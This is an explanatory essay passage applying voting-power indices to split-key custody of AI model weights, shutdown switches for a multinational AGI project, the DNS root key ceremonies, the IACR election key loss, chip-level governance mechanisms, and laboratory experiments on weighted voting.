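The first holder's share alone reveals nothing about the secret. A share of 1 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 5, a secret of 4 with a slope of 8, and every other possible secret with exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely. Utkarsh Gupta and Hessam Mahdavifar call this "all-or-nothing" security in an abstract that the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) posted in October 2025.

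To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve with two random numbers instead of one. In general, k − 1 random numbers give a threshold of k. Real secrets have dozens of digits. For an AI model, the secret would be the key that encrypts the weights, because the weights fill a far larger file. Every holder could keep a copy of the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.

### A split key as a voting game

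A k-of-n scheme is the weighted voting game [k; 1, 1, …, 1]. A holder has a swing when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 holders agree to act. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

Penrose-Banzhaf measure of each holder = C(n − 1, k − 1) ÷ 2^(n − 1)

When any k of n holders can use a key together, n − k + 1 holders can block its use by refusing, because fewer than k are then left. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two holders can block. Each holder's decision determines the outcome in 2 of the 4 possible combinations of the other two holders' choices, so each has a measure of 50%.

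The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices stay at 1/n whatever the threshold, so only the unscaled measure and Coleman's figures help in choosing k.

| Scheme | Holders needed to block | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 100% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3-of-7 | 5 | 23.4% | 77.3% | 15.2% | 51.7% |
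| 5-of-7 | 3 | 23.4% | 22.7% | 51.7% | 15.2% |
| 6-of-9 | 4 | 21.9% | 25.4% | 43.1% | 14.7% |
| 1-of-9 | 9 | 0.4% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 9-of-9 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |

The percentages assume that each holder tosses a coin, which is an odd picture of people who approve routine requests almost every time.

### Nine founders and one set of model weights

Under Forethought's plan for an AGI project, the nine founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, if this proves technically feasible. Two thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to decrypt them. There are 84 sets of six founders, 36 of seven, 9 of eight and 1 of all nine, so 130 of the 512 possible coalitions can unlock the weights. Any four founders can block decryption. Each founder's choice decides the outcome in 56 of the 256 ways the other eight can act, or 21.9%.

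The United States can veto any major decision in the project's votes, but it cannot veto the unlocking of a model, because 37 of the 130 unlocking coalitions do not include it. Six of its partners could therefore decrypt a model that the US had refused to release. They might also be able to run it, since half of the project's computing power would be outside the US.

Splitting the keys would also make up for a gap in the draft treaty. The draft could let the US pass major decisions alone in the early years, but the US would still need five partners to unlock the weights. MacAskill wants the split for this kind of protection, in case the US takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

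Alliances could weaken the US much further. If the four smaller Five Eyes countries always used their keys together, and the four chip-supplying countries did the same, the scheme would become [6; 4, 4, 1]. Opening the model weights would then require both groups, and the US would be a dummy, meaning its key would never affect the outcome. The US would probably not accept this if its negotiators did the calculation.

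The plan could also mean that the founders hold pieces of the model itself instead of pieces of a key, which would be a weaker arrangement. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) removed parts of trained networks and measured how much further training was needed to restore the original performance, given all the original training data or the original simulated environment. Unlike a missing key share, a missing piece of a model can be rebuilt by the other parties through further training. The amount of training needed depended less on the number of missing parameters than on their type and location, so two founders with equally large pieces could have vetoes of very different strength. Running the split model would also require every founder's piece unless the project stored duplicates, so splitting would not produce a two-thirds rule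 by itself.

### Starting and stopping

Any four founders can refuse to unlock a model, but this does not affect one that is already running. Stopping a running model would require the project's kill switches. The plan does not specify whether the leader of one founding country could use a switch alone.

If so, stopping is a 1-of-9 scheme, and any founder could shut down the whole project. A founder has a swing only when none of the other eight has acted, so its Penrose-Banzhaf measure is just 1/256, which makes the switch look almost worthless. Coleman's power to initiate, however, is 1, because the only losing coalition is the empty one, and any founder can turn it into a winning one.

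The founder's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is low because it is calculated as if each leader decided by coin toss, in which case the other leaders would almost certainly have stopped the machines already. In reality, leaders would rarely want a shutdown, so a founder who wanted one would usually find that nobody else had acted.

A 9-of-9 switch also gives each founder a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1/256, although here a single founder can prevent any shutdown but needs the other eight to cause one. The measure cannot distinguish these two positions, so anyone comparing rules for stopping an AI system needs the Coleman measures.

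A shutdown switch that one leader can use alone is also easy to misuse. The leader might misread a warning, or a hacker might steal the leader's credentials. A government could threaten a shutdown to get a larger share of the profits, and New Zealand's threat would be as strong as the US's. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that parties who share control might shut a system down so often that it is no longer worth sharing.

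Suppose each founder has a 1% chance per year of wrongly trying to shut the project down, and a 50% chance of acting when a shutdown is necessary. If the founders err and act independently, the risks are as follows.

| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 9.0% |
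| 4 | 0.0001% | 25.4% |

Requiring a second founder makes wrongful shutdowns about 25 times less likely, and necessary ones still succeed 98% of the time. The risk for two or more founders is lower than the middle column shows, because the column counts wrongful attempts made months apart as if they could combine. But a mistaken shutdown may lose only a few days of work, while a failure to stop a dangerous system could be irreversible. That is an argument for letting one founder shut the machines down alone, provided that the others can soon restart them.

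The restart rule therefore affects how much influence a switch gives. If a restart needs six founders, any founder can turn the machines off, and any four can keep them off. If the US can restart them alone, its partners can only pause them. Custody also matters, because a switch inside an American data centre works only as long as the people guarding the building leave it connected.

The project could also make consent expire. If six of the nine founders had to combine their keys every month to keep a model running, as they must to unlock it, any four could stop it by withholding theirs.

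### The internet's root key

The longest-running public example of a shared key is probably the master key that protects the internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as icann.org into numerical addresses. Computers use the key to check that the root zone, the top level of the system, is genuine. ICANN manages it "through its affiliate PTI", according to a resolution in ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings*. PTI publishes its rules under the name IANA.

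PTI normally uses the key four times a year, at filmed ceremonies that each produce about three months of signatures. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that stores the key. If all the devices fail, five of seven other people can help rebuild the key from a backup. None of these holders may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

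Both groups have the same Penrose-Banzhaf measure, 23.4%, but their Coleman figures are reversed. The 3-of-7 rule makes routine signing easy and blocking hard, and the 5-of-7 rule makes it hard to assemble the backup key improperly. This pairing is sensible because a missed signature could disrupt the internet, while the backup is rarely needed and would be valuable to a thief.

These figures overstate the officers' real power. PTI has two facilities, in California and Virginia, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven officers for each. Blocking a signature would take five refusals at each site, or 10 of the 14 officers. An officer's chance of casting the deciding vote falls to 5.3%, because a vote at one site matters only if the other site cannot sign.

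The officers also do not carry the credentials that activate the device, only physical keys to the safe deposit boxes inside PTI's own facilities where the credentials are stored. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open if the officers are unavailable and time is short. If the facilities are also inaccessible, staff can create a temporary key elsewhere. These provisions are for disasters, but nothing physical would prevent PTI from using them against officers who refused to cooperate. The officers' main protection is that everyone would know, since the procedure requires staff to film the event and sign statements about it.

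Two problems in 2020 tested some of these arrangements at PTI. Its president, Davies, recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe failed to open on 11 February, the day before a ceremony, and that drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic prevented the officers from travelling to the April ceremony, so four of the community representatives transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them.

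Three credentials are enough to activate the device, so for that ceremony the staff of one organisation could meet a threshold designed for independent outsiders. The remaining safeguards were procedural. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the board approved the plan, different staff members held the credentials, the representatives took part remotely and anyone could watch online. The seven people present produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that no further ceremony would be necessary that year. The officers' geographical spread, which made collusion difficult, had also left none of them able to travel.

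Replacing the key requires cooperation well beyond PTI. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* dates the creation of the current key to April 2024, and the root zone switched to it on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, relays ICANN's report that the change went as planned, although some systems may have had problems. The long preparation gives network operators worldwide time to adopt the new key. A temporary emergency key would depend on the same operators accepting it quickly, which probably limits PTI more than the officers' formal votes do.

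A project that copied these rules for AI would have to reconsider the emergency powers. Overriding officers who can't be reached keeps the internet working, but overriding absent founders could release a dangerous model, so the safer default would be to leave the weights locked.

### An election lost with one key

In the 2025 online election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted votes. Counting the votes required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to manipulate the result or read individual ballots. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement in which the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that recovering the result was technically impossible.

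The association had to rerun the election. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that decrypting the second vote required only two of the three trustees. heise online's *WTF* adds that the association introduced a written procedure for handling keys and that Yung resigned as a trustee.

In a 3-of-3 scheme, every holder has a veto, and losing a key has the same effect as using that veto forever. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing their key, all three keep theirs with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the scheme fails 14.3% of the time. A 2-of-3 scheme fails only if at least two holders lose their keys, which happens 0.7% of the time. But it lets two holders collude, which the 3-of-3 rule was meant to prevent.

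Adding holders can reduce both risks. The last column of the table gives the chance that a thief collects enough keys to open the file, if each key has a 5% chance of being stolen.

| Scheme | Locked forever through lost keys | Opened with stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.06% | 0.0001% |

A 3-of-5 scheme is safer than 2-of-3 against both loss and theft, and a reader of Schneier's blog suggested it for the election. These figures assume that losses and thefts are independent. One event can affect every holder, as the pandemic showed, and a flaw in a brand of key storage they all use could do the same.

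Losing a key changes the balance of power even if the file can still be unlocked. If one of the AGI project's nine founders lost its key, unlocking would still take six of the remaining eight, so three founders could block it instead of four. Each remaining founder's power to prevent would rise from 43.1% to 56.8%. A founder that wanted to make unlocking harder might have a reason to "lose" its key. The DNS rules partly address this by requiring each recovery holder to prove once a year that they still have their share.

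### Unequal shares

A dealer can give one holder several shares. For example, to make the AGI project's keys match its votes, the dealer could give the US four shares and each of the other eight founders one, with a threshold of nine, written [9; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The other eight founders have only eight shares together, so they can't reach the threshold without the US, and the US needs five of them to reach it. The 93 winning coalitions are the same ones that could pass a major decision if the US held two thirds of the votes and needed the consent of six founders, counting itself.

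This would give the US its veto but also make it a single point of failure. If the US lost its shares, nobody could ever open the weights, just as nobody could count the IACR's votes. Any veto built into a key scheme carries this risk, whereas a member of a voting body that loses its credentials can get new ones.

Counting key shares is as misleading a guide to influence as counting votes. If using a key takes 51 shares and three holders have 50, 49 and 1, the holder of 49 might even be worse off than the holder of 1, because it has to guard many more secrets for the same influence.

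Some voting rules need more than one layer of key splitting, such as chamber voting among four groups of five holders. The dealer can split the key into four pieces that are all necessary, then share each piece among one group's members in a 3-of-5 scheme. In principle, a dealer could reproduce any voting rule in which extra support never turns a win into a loss, by splitting the key separately for each winning coalition that needs all its members. But with many such coalitions, each holder would have to keep many shares.

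Changing the holders' weights is harder than changing votes in a charter. If a dealer issues new shares of the same key, former holders who kept enough of the old shares could still combine them. To prevent this, the project would have to encrypt the model again with a new key and destroy the old file. The problem would recur in a project whose ownership changes as governments buy equity. A May 2026 paper by Sunghyeon Jo, listed in RSS Parrot's *IACR News*, examines the security of joint digital signatures when the signers have unequal weights that change over time.

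### Approval built into chips

Shared keys can also control the hardware that AI runs on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which could report what the chip was doing or block computations that broke agreed rules.

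The rules would need updates, and a party that could issue them on its own would control every chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore suggests that an update, or the lack of one, could require approval from k of n parties. Cryptographic signatures would show which parties had approved. A party would find it much harder to prove that it had not secretly signed another update, because it would probably need evidence from every device that held its private key.

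Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider requiring consensus among designated approvers, or alternatively a supermajority. They also discuss updates that expire and a baseline set of rules to fall back on. The fallback can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose nine governments must renew the rules every year and six must agree. Any four can then let the rules lapse by refusing to renew them. If the chips stop working when the rules lapse, those four can shut them down. If the chips return to the baseline rules, the four can only undo what the larger group has added.

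An update can also change how the chips accept later updates. Six governments could use a single update to remove the other three from the list of approvers, making them dummies permanently. A higher threshold for such changes would protect them, much as constitutions make amendments harder to pass than ordinary laws. But if all nine had to agree, any government could block a necessary reform.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between rules that bind all users equally and discretionary powers to restrict particular chips. A government that votes for a general rule also restricts its own chips, which discourages it from choosing unreasonable rules. Under a discretionary power, a coalition can shut down one country's chips and leave its own running. A country in the minority risks losing control of its chips, so it has much more reason to insist on a veto.

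Rival blocs might not trust a single supplier of the second processor. Aarne and Petrie describe one option in which each bloc provides its own processor and the device locks if the two processors disagree. This is a 2-of-2 scheme in hardware, so either bloc could stop a chip by making its processor disagree. Countries outside both blocs would have no key, but they could trust the chips as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude.

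### What split keys cannot control

A shared key protects a model's weights only while they are encrypted. Once someone has decrypted the weights and kept a copy, the other holders cannot lock that copy by withdrawing consent. Whoever has the copy is a dictator over it and everyone else is a dummy, whatever the threshold was. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) refers to the "copy problem" with datasets, and suggests that their owners keep the data and allow only limited access through a controlled interface.

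Before anyone splits a key, the company that trains a model already has the weights in readable form, unless the training takes place entirely inside protected hardware. PTI reduces the equivalent risk by generating its backup key inside a secure device and exporting it only in shares, so that no person or organisation ever holds the whole key. An AI project that hired an outside company to train its model would need similar control over that company's computers from the start.

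*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two ways to use a model without handing over a readable copy. The parties could run it inside trusted hardware that proves which program is running, or split every parameter into shares and compute on the shares. *Comparison of encrypted control approaches and tutorial on dynamic systems* (2022) explains that the second method works for linear operations, such as addition, as long as the computing parties do not collude. With either method, each use can still require the holders' consent, so their influence lasts beyond the first decryption.

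Trusted hardware has to be very reliable for this purpose. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. They propose detailed tests on perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices, which would detect a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time but a single compromised device only 0.1% of the time. They also recommend supervised factories, chip registers and random inspections, which would make a successful attack much harder.

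Key holders also cannot control models that others train without them. Governments would need inspections to find older chips that lack the second processor, and a country able to make its own chips could leave that processor out. Aarne and Petrie see no technical mechanism to prevent this, so governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips the agreement covers. In those talks, a chip-making country's influence would come from what it could build alone, even if its signature were only one of nine.

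## Laboratory experiments on weighted voting

In a body such as [51; 49, 49, 2], any two parties can pass a decision, so the standard measures give all three the same power. But the party with 2 votes will do as well as the others only if people recognise this when they bargain. Economists have tested whether people recognise it by giving volunteers votes and a sum of money to divide.

In the usual design, three to five students sit at separate computers without knowing who else is in their group. Each holds a set number of votes, and the group decides how to divide a sum of money. A division takes effect once it has enough votes, and anyone it leaves out gets nothing. The students play again in new groups, usually for ten rounds or more, and the researchers pay them according to the divisions they agreed on. The researchers measure a role's power by its average earnings, which they compare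 with its share of the votes and with the power indices. They can change the votes or the threshold while keeping everything else the same, which they could not do in a real council or board.

### Equal power with unequal votes

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed the main rival to the indices, a rule that coalition partners divide their gains in proportion to the votes each contributes. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, point out that parties in parliamentary democracies typically divide gains this way, whereas in most bargaining theories a party's gains depend on its ability to form different majorities.

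In *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004) describe an experiment in which three players with 45, 45 and 9 votes divided $30 by majority vote. A computer picked a player at random, with probability proportional to votes, to propose a division, and picked again if the proposal failed. Under Gamson's law, coalition partners share the money in proportion to their votes, so a 45-vote player would get 45/54, or 83%, in a coalition with the 9-vote player.

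When 45-vote players passed a proposal, they kept an average of 53% in their first session and 54% when they returned for another. In a comparison game with 33 votes each, successful proposers kept 49% and then 55%. Returning 45-vote players also gave about the same share to a partner with 9 votes (38%) as to a partner with 45 (37%). The number of votes a player held therefore made almost no difference to the split. Being the proposer helped a little, but proposers kept much less than the two thirds that standard bargaining theory predicts, because partners refused low offers.

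A sense of fairness may have produced this result, since each player kept their whole share, so an even split looked fair whatever the votes were. The same researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which players with 2, 2 and 1 votes took turns demanding part of $50. In one version, players kept their whole share. In the other, 2-vote players kept only half of theirs, as if they had to split it with someone they represented. Fairness and Gamson's law then both favour giving the 2-vote player two thirds. Each version had 33 students, 15 of whom returned for another session.

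| Average share in two-player coalitions | 1 vote, first session | 2 votes, first session | 1 vote, returning | 2 votes, returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players keep their whole share | 51% | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| 2-vote players keep half | 42% | 54% | 46% | 52% |

The pairs do not add up to 100%, mainly because some coalitions consisted of two 2-vote players. When the players had others to provide for, extra votes did bring more money, though far less than two thirds. The gap narrowed with practice. This version is probably closer to international negotiations, where a delegate from a large country can argue that more people depend on the result.

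The researchers also analysed their own data with the regression that political scientists commonly use to study coalition governments, and the result favoured Gamson's law. This regression ignores another of Gamson's predictions, that a large party will always choose the smallest partner that gives it a majority. When they accounted for that prediction, the result favoured equal division. A good fit between votes and gains in real coalitions may therefore be weaker evidence for Gamson's law than it looks.

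### Whether experience removes the error

In *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) say people have a "power illusion" when they treat extra votes as extra power even though the votes create no new winning coalitions. They had groups of five divide 150 tokens over 20 rounds. Some groups played [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], and others played [18; 9, 8, 7, 6, 5]. The two games are equivalent because in both, any three members can win and no two can. In the second game, the three smallest members have exactly 18 votes together, and the two largest have only 17.

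In the early rounds of the second game, players with more votes claimed more and earned more. These effects shrank or disappeared with experience, though more slowly in complicated settings. Experienced proposers tended to offer more to partners with fewer votes. A ten-minute break halfway through also seemed to help players understand the game's real structure. The conference version, Maaser, Traub and Paetzel (2017), emphasised "strong evidence" of the illusion and concluded that designers of voting systems should consider how votes look. That advice still makes sense for a body whose members are new to its rules.

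People who practice with one set of votes don't necessarily learn to judge another. In *Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting Games*, Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe (2015) asked 360 students in Japan to choose repeatedly between two committees. In one pair, the student would have 1 vote in either [6; 1, 2, 3, 4] or [6; 1, 1, 4, 4]. A computer randomly picked a minimal winning coalition, meaning one that would lose if any member left, and divided 120 points equally among its members, so there was no bargaining.

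The first committee has three such coalitions (2 with 4, 3 with 4, and 1 with 2 and 3), and the student belongs to one. The second also has three (the two 4s together, and each 4 with both 1s), and the student belongs to two. All of the student's coalitions have three members, so the second committee is worth 26.7 points on average and the first 13.3. Only 31 of 90 students chose the second committee at their first attempt.

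Over 40 rounds, students became better at this choice, even when the researchers never told them what they had earned. Other students saw the pair above for the first time after 40 rounds with a different pair of committees. Of the 30 who had received no feedback on their earnings, 21 chose correctly, compared with 10 of the 30 who had seen every member's payoff after each round and 9 of 30 newcomers. Guerci and colleagues had expected the students with feedback to do better than those without it. Perhaps students who saw no results had to think about the votes instead.

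But in the reverse order, experience made first choices worse. On the pair containing [14; 5, 3, 7, 7] and [14; 5, 4, 6, 7], 67 of the 90 students who began with it chose correctly, compared with 48 of the 90 who had first practised on the harder pair. A formula set the payoffs, so the experiment shows whether people can work out a rule about votes, but not whether real bargaining follows that rule.

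### Adding a member

Two experiments at the University of Nottingham, each with 160 students, tested the paradox of new members using the three bodies from Brams and Affuso's examples. Each group had 120 points to divide. In the veto body, [5; 3, 2, 2], the member with 3 votes needs one of the other two to win, as A does in [51; 50, 49, 1]. In the equal body, [4; 3, 2, 2], any two members can win. The enlarged body, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], adds a newcomer whose vote lets the two 2-vote members win without the 3-vote member.

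Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, let all members post and change proposals at any time, and the first proposal to reach the threshold took effect. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, used a stricter procedure in which all members submitted proposals, the computer chose one at random, and the group voted on it. If it failed, they started again.

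The table compares average earnings with the number of points each index predicts. The figures in brackets are for the last four of ten rounds.

| Body and member | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Free bargaining | Random proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, 3 votes | 72 | 80 | 80.6 (91.1) | 69.5 (78.7) |
| Veto, 2 votes | 24 | 20 | 19.7 (14.4) | 25.2 (20.6) |
| Equal, 3 votes | 40 | 40 | 46.2 (47.2) | 41.4 (40.8) |
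| Equal, 2 votes | 40 | 40 | 36.9 (36.4) | 38.9 (39.6) |
| Enlarged, 3 votes | 50 | 50 | 59.7 (68.9) | 52.8 (51.0) |
| Enlarged, 2 votes | 30 | 30 | 27.3 (25.1) | 29.8 (30.6) |
| Enlarged, newcomer | 10 | 10 | 5.6 (0.9) | 7.6 (7.7) |

Adding a member raised an existing member's earnings in both experiments. The 2-vote members earned more in the enlarged body than in the veto body, and the 3-vote member earned more in the enlarged body than in the equal one. All four differences were statistically significant.

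The 2-vote members gained from being able to join the newcomer and exclude the 3-vote member, although they did so in only 8 of 160 games with free bargaining. Because they had this option, the 3-vote member had to offer them better terms. Under the random-proposer procedure, the 3-vote member got about 77 points from a two-member coalition in the veto body, but about 66 in the enlarged one. Most of this influence would not show up in a count of how often each coalition forms.

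The 3-vote member did better in the enlarged body than in the equal one for a different reason. With random proposers, this member got about the same from each winning coalition in both bodies (64 and 66 points), but belonged to 85% of the minimal winning coalitions in the enlarged body and 63% in the equal one. With free bargaining, it also got more from each winning coalition it joined.

The equal body is another test of whether extra votes bring extra money. With random proposers, the small difference in earnings was not significant. With free bargaining, the 3-vote member earned about 10 points more than the average 2-vote member, and practice did not close the gap. The extra vote probably does not explain this, because the two 2-vote members, players 2 and 3, also earned different amounts. Player 2 joined equal two-way splits more than twice as often as player 3. The order of names on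 the screen may have influenced whom people chose as partners.

The indices predicted the direction of these changes better than their size. In the veto body, the 3-vote member earned between 58% and 76% of the prize, depending on the procedure and the rounds counted. The nucleolus predicts that this member would get everything, and also wrongly predicts that enlarging the equal body would not help the 3-vote member. The Shapley-Shubik figure of 67% is closer. With free bargaining, the member's average share over all ten rounds nearly equals that figure, but this is partly a coincidence because the average combines lower earnings in early rounds with higher earnings later.

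A theory based on self-interested players did even worse at predicting amounts under the random-proposer procedure. It predicted that the member with a veto would take 118 of the 120 points and that 2-vote members would accept 2 points. In the last four rounds, however, 2-vote members rejected 11 of 19 offers of 40 points. People did become less generous over the rounds. In each experiment, 17 of 48 groups divided the points equally among all members in the first round, and only two did so in the last.

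### The power to make proposals

In the last four rounds, the 3-vote member of the enlarged body earned 69 points with free bargaining and 51 with random proposers, although the votes and the threshold were the same. The newcomer earned about 1 point with free bargaining and 8 with random proposers, a procedure that guaranteed it a one-in-four chance of having its proposal put to the vote. Coalitions that excluded the 3-vote member formed in 19% of these later games with random proposers, compared with one game in 64 with free bargaining. The two experiments recruited different students, so other differences may have contributed, but a gap this large suggests that the right to make proposals can be worth as much as extra votes.

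*Recognition probability in legislative bargaining* tests the right to propose more directly. In theory, being more likely to make the next proposal can hurt a member, because others may leave that member out of their coalitions. In the experiment, a higher chance of proposing benefited people in every version except one, in which the researchers automated the second of two rounds. Proposers often preferred partners who were more likely to propose next.

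In *A methodological note on a weighted voting experiment*, Guerci, Hanaki and colleagues (2014) repeated Montero's design but changed whether people kept the same role and whether they could approve several proposals at once. These changes affected how often minimal winning coalitions formed, so the exact earnings in any one of these experiments are a poor guide to what a real body would do under its own rules of procedure.

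### Dividing a prize and deciding about safety

These experiments measure P-power, a member's expected share of a prize, so they are more relevant to bargaining over an AI project's profits or computing time than to a vote on releasing a dangerous model. Members used a veto to get more money, not to prevent a decision. Players earned nothing unless they reached an agreement, and they reached one in all 960 games of the two Nottingham experiments. But a government that vetoes a model's release may want there to be no agreement. The results therefore provide little evidence about the power to prevent action, which matters most for safety.

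An experiment on I-power would give each participant separate reasons to support or oppose a series of proposals. The researchers would need to find out whether participants vote independently or instead follow allies, trade votes or give way to the largest member. They can calculate how often a member has a swing when everyone votes independently, so they would not need to test that.

The experiments also cannot show whether to use the Banzhaf or the Shapley-Shubik index. The two indices make the same predictions about earnings in the equal and enlarged bodies, and their predictions differ by only 8 points for the member with a veto. They diverge most in a body with one large member and many small ones, which groups of three to five people cannot reproduce.

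The researchers reshuffled their groups to stop people from building reputations, whereas governments and trustees deal with the same partners for years. A small state that accepts a poor deal today may expect a favour later or fear worse offers. The stakes were also low, with average earnings of about £12 in the Nottingham experiments.

Real members may also get much less practice than the students, who played the same game ten or twenty times within an hour or two. An AI project might make only a few major decisions a year, so its members could remain at the stage where the power illusion is strongest, though governments can hire advisers to count the winning coalitions.

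## How well the measures match influence in practice

Laboratory volunteers bargain with strangers over small sums, but governments, trustees and shareholders have allies, histories and opinions that make their votes depend on one another. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure treats each vote as an independent coin toss, and critics argue that figures based on such an unrealistic assumption are of little use for judging real influence.

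The assumption that everyone votes as if tossing a coin can matter a great deal. If it holds, each director on a board of seven decides the outcome 31.25% of the time, which is how often the other six split evenly. If most proposals are popular and each director has a 90% chance of voting yes, that falls to 1.5% (20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³), yet each director still has one seventh of the power on the Banzhaf index. A shared tendency like this distorts the absolute figures but not the relative ones, while an alliance between two particular directors distorts both.

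### Elections are not coin tosses

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption against election results. If a million voters each tossed a coin, the winning side would almost never get more than 50.2% of the vote. The typical margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with 100 times as many voters would have margins a tenth as large.

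The researchers fitted a curve to the state results of US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, with the margin proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. Coin tossing implies a power of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16. At that value, the larger state's margins would be about half the smaller state's, rather than the tenth implied by coin tossing. The best-fitting powers for US state legislative, congressional, and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

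A simulation by Gelman and colleagues suggests that real elections differ from the coin-toss model because millions of voters react to the same events, such as a recession or scandal. They took presidential results by congressional district, shifted each year's national result to 50%, and shuffled the 435 districts at random into artificial states. This removed the swings of opinion that move a whole state, region or country at once. The best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value of −0.5.

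This result undermines the square-root calculation that New York City used to defend its Board of Estimate. Penrose used the same reasoning to argue that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. Taken literally, the election data would support a ratio of about 63 to 1. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend the exact formula behind that ratio and conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair.

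The test covers mass electorates, not a council of nine governments. For the stage at which states combine their electoral votes, the researchers themselves use the coin-toss result that a state's chance of deciding the election is roughly proportional to its votes. But shared influences could affect a small council too, since a war or a serious AI accident would change every member's mind at once. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, stress that any calculation of voting power depends on a statistical model of how people vote. One alternative to the coin-toss model groups voters in a tree of districts, states and countries, where voters closer together in the tree are more likely to agree.

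### Preferences and control of the agenda

Political scientists who study the EU object to power indices more broadly. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that the indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also argue that no index can capture the strategic effects of legislative procedure, especially who sets the agenda. Koenig and Braeuninger (1997) summarise the related complaint that studies of the Council alone leave out its dealings with the European Commission and Parliament.

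In some EU procedures, the Commission writes a proposal that ministers can accept by qualified majority but can amend only unanimously. Suppose seven governments with equal votes share an AI system under such a rule, and a proposal passes if five accept it. The system currently has no required safety testing period, and the governments' ideal periods are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 months. Each government accepts any proposal that is closer to its ideal than no testing.

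If the official who writes the proposals wants short tests, they can propose 2 months, which all seven governments will accept. An official who wants long tests can propose 11.9 months. The government that wants 6 months finds this slightly better than nothing, and the four that want more also accept. In both cases, at least one government will refuse any given amendment. The seven governments have equal power on every index, but the choice of official changes the outcome by almost ten months. The swing counts are correct for the governments, but they leave out the official, who has the most influence in the system despite having no vote.

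Alliances matter less if they change from one issue to the next. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the standard Banzhaf index for the Council with three variants that use empirical information. On average the variants converge towards the standard index, which suggests that the states had no fixed order of preference and formed no stable winning coalition. This supports using the standard index for a long series of decisions, but it is little help in a single dispute or in a body where the same two blocs always oppose each other.

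Models that include preferences have problems too, because researchers usually have to estimate what each government wanted, and how strongly, from interviews with experts. *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* finds that two large datasets on EU decisions do not contain enough information to tell rival models apart after allowing for measurement error. Even if Garrett and Tsebelis are right about what the indices omit, adding it does not guarantee a better estimate of influence.

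### Whether a measure of rules has to predict votes

Max Albert went further in an article subtitled "Measurement without theory". He argued that the indices neither predict nor explain votes, and that the approach is a branch of probability theory that "can safely be ignored by political scientists". Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, replied that the approach is mainly meant for designing and assessing rules, for example by calculating how much more power a rule gives Italy than Spain.

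Felsenthal and Machover also predicted that the Council would tend to get stuck under the Treaty of Nice, which set new voting rules for 27 member states. They calculated that few combinations of votes could pass a proposal. Lane and Mæland, in *Coordination in N-Person Games*, give figures for an earlier stage of the enlargement. If states voted at random, 7.8% of proposals would have passed with 15 members, and only 3.6% with 25.

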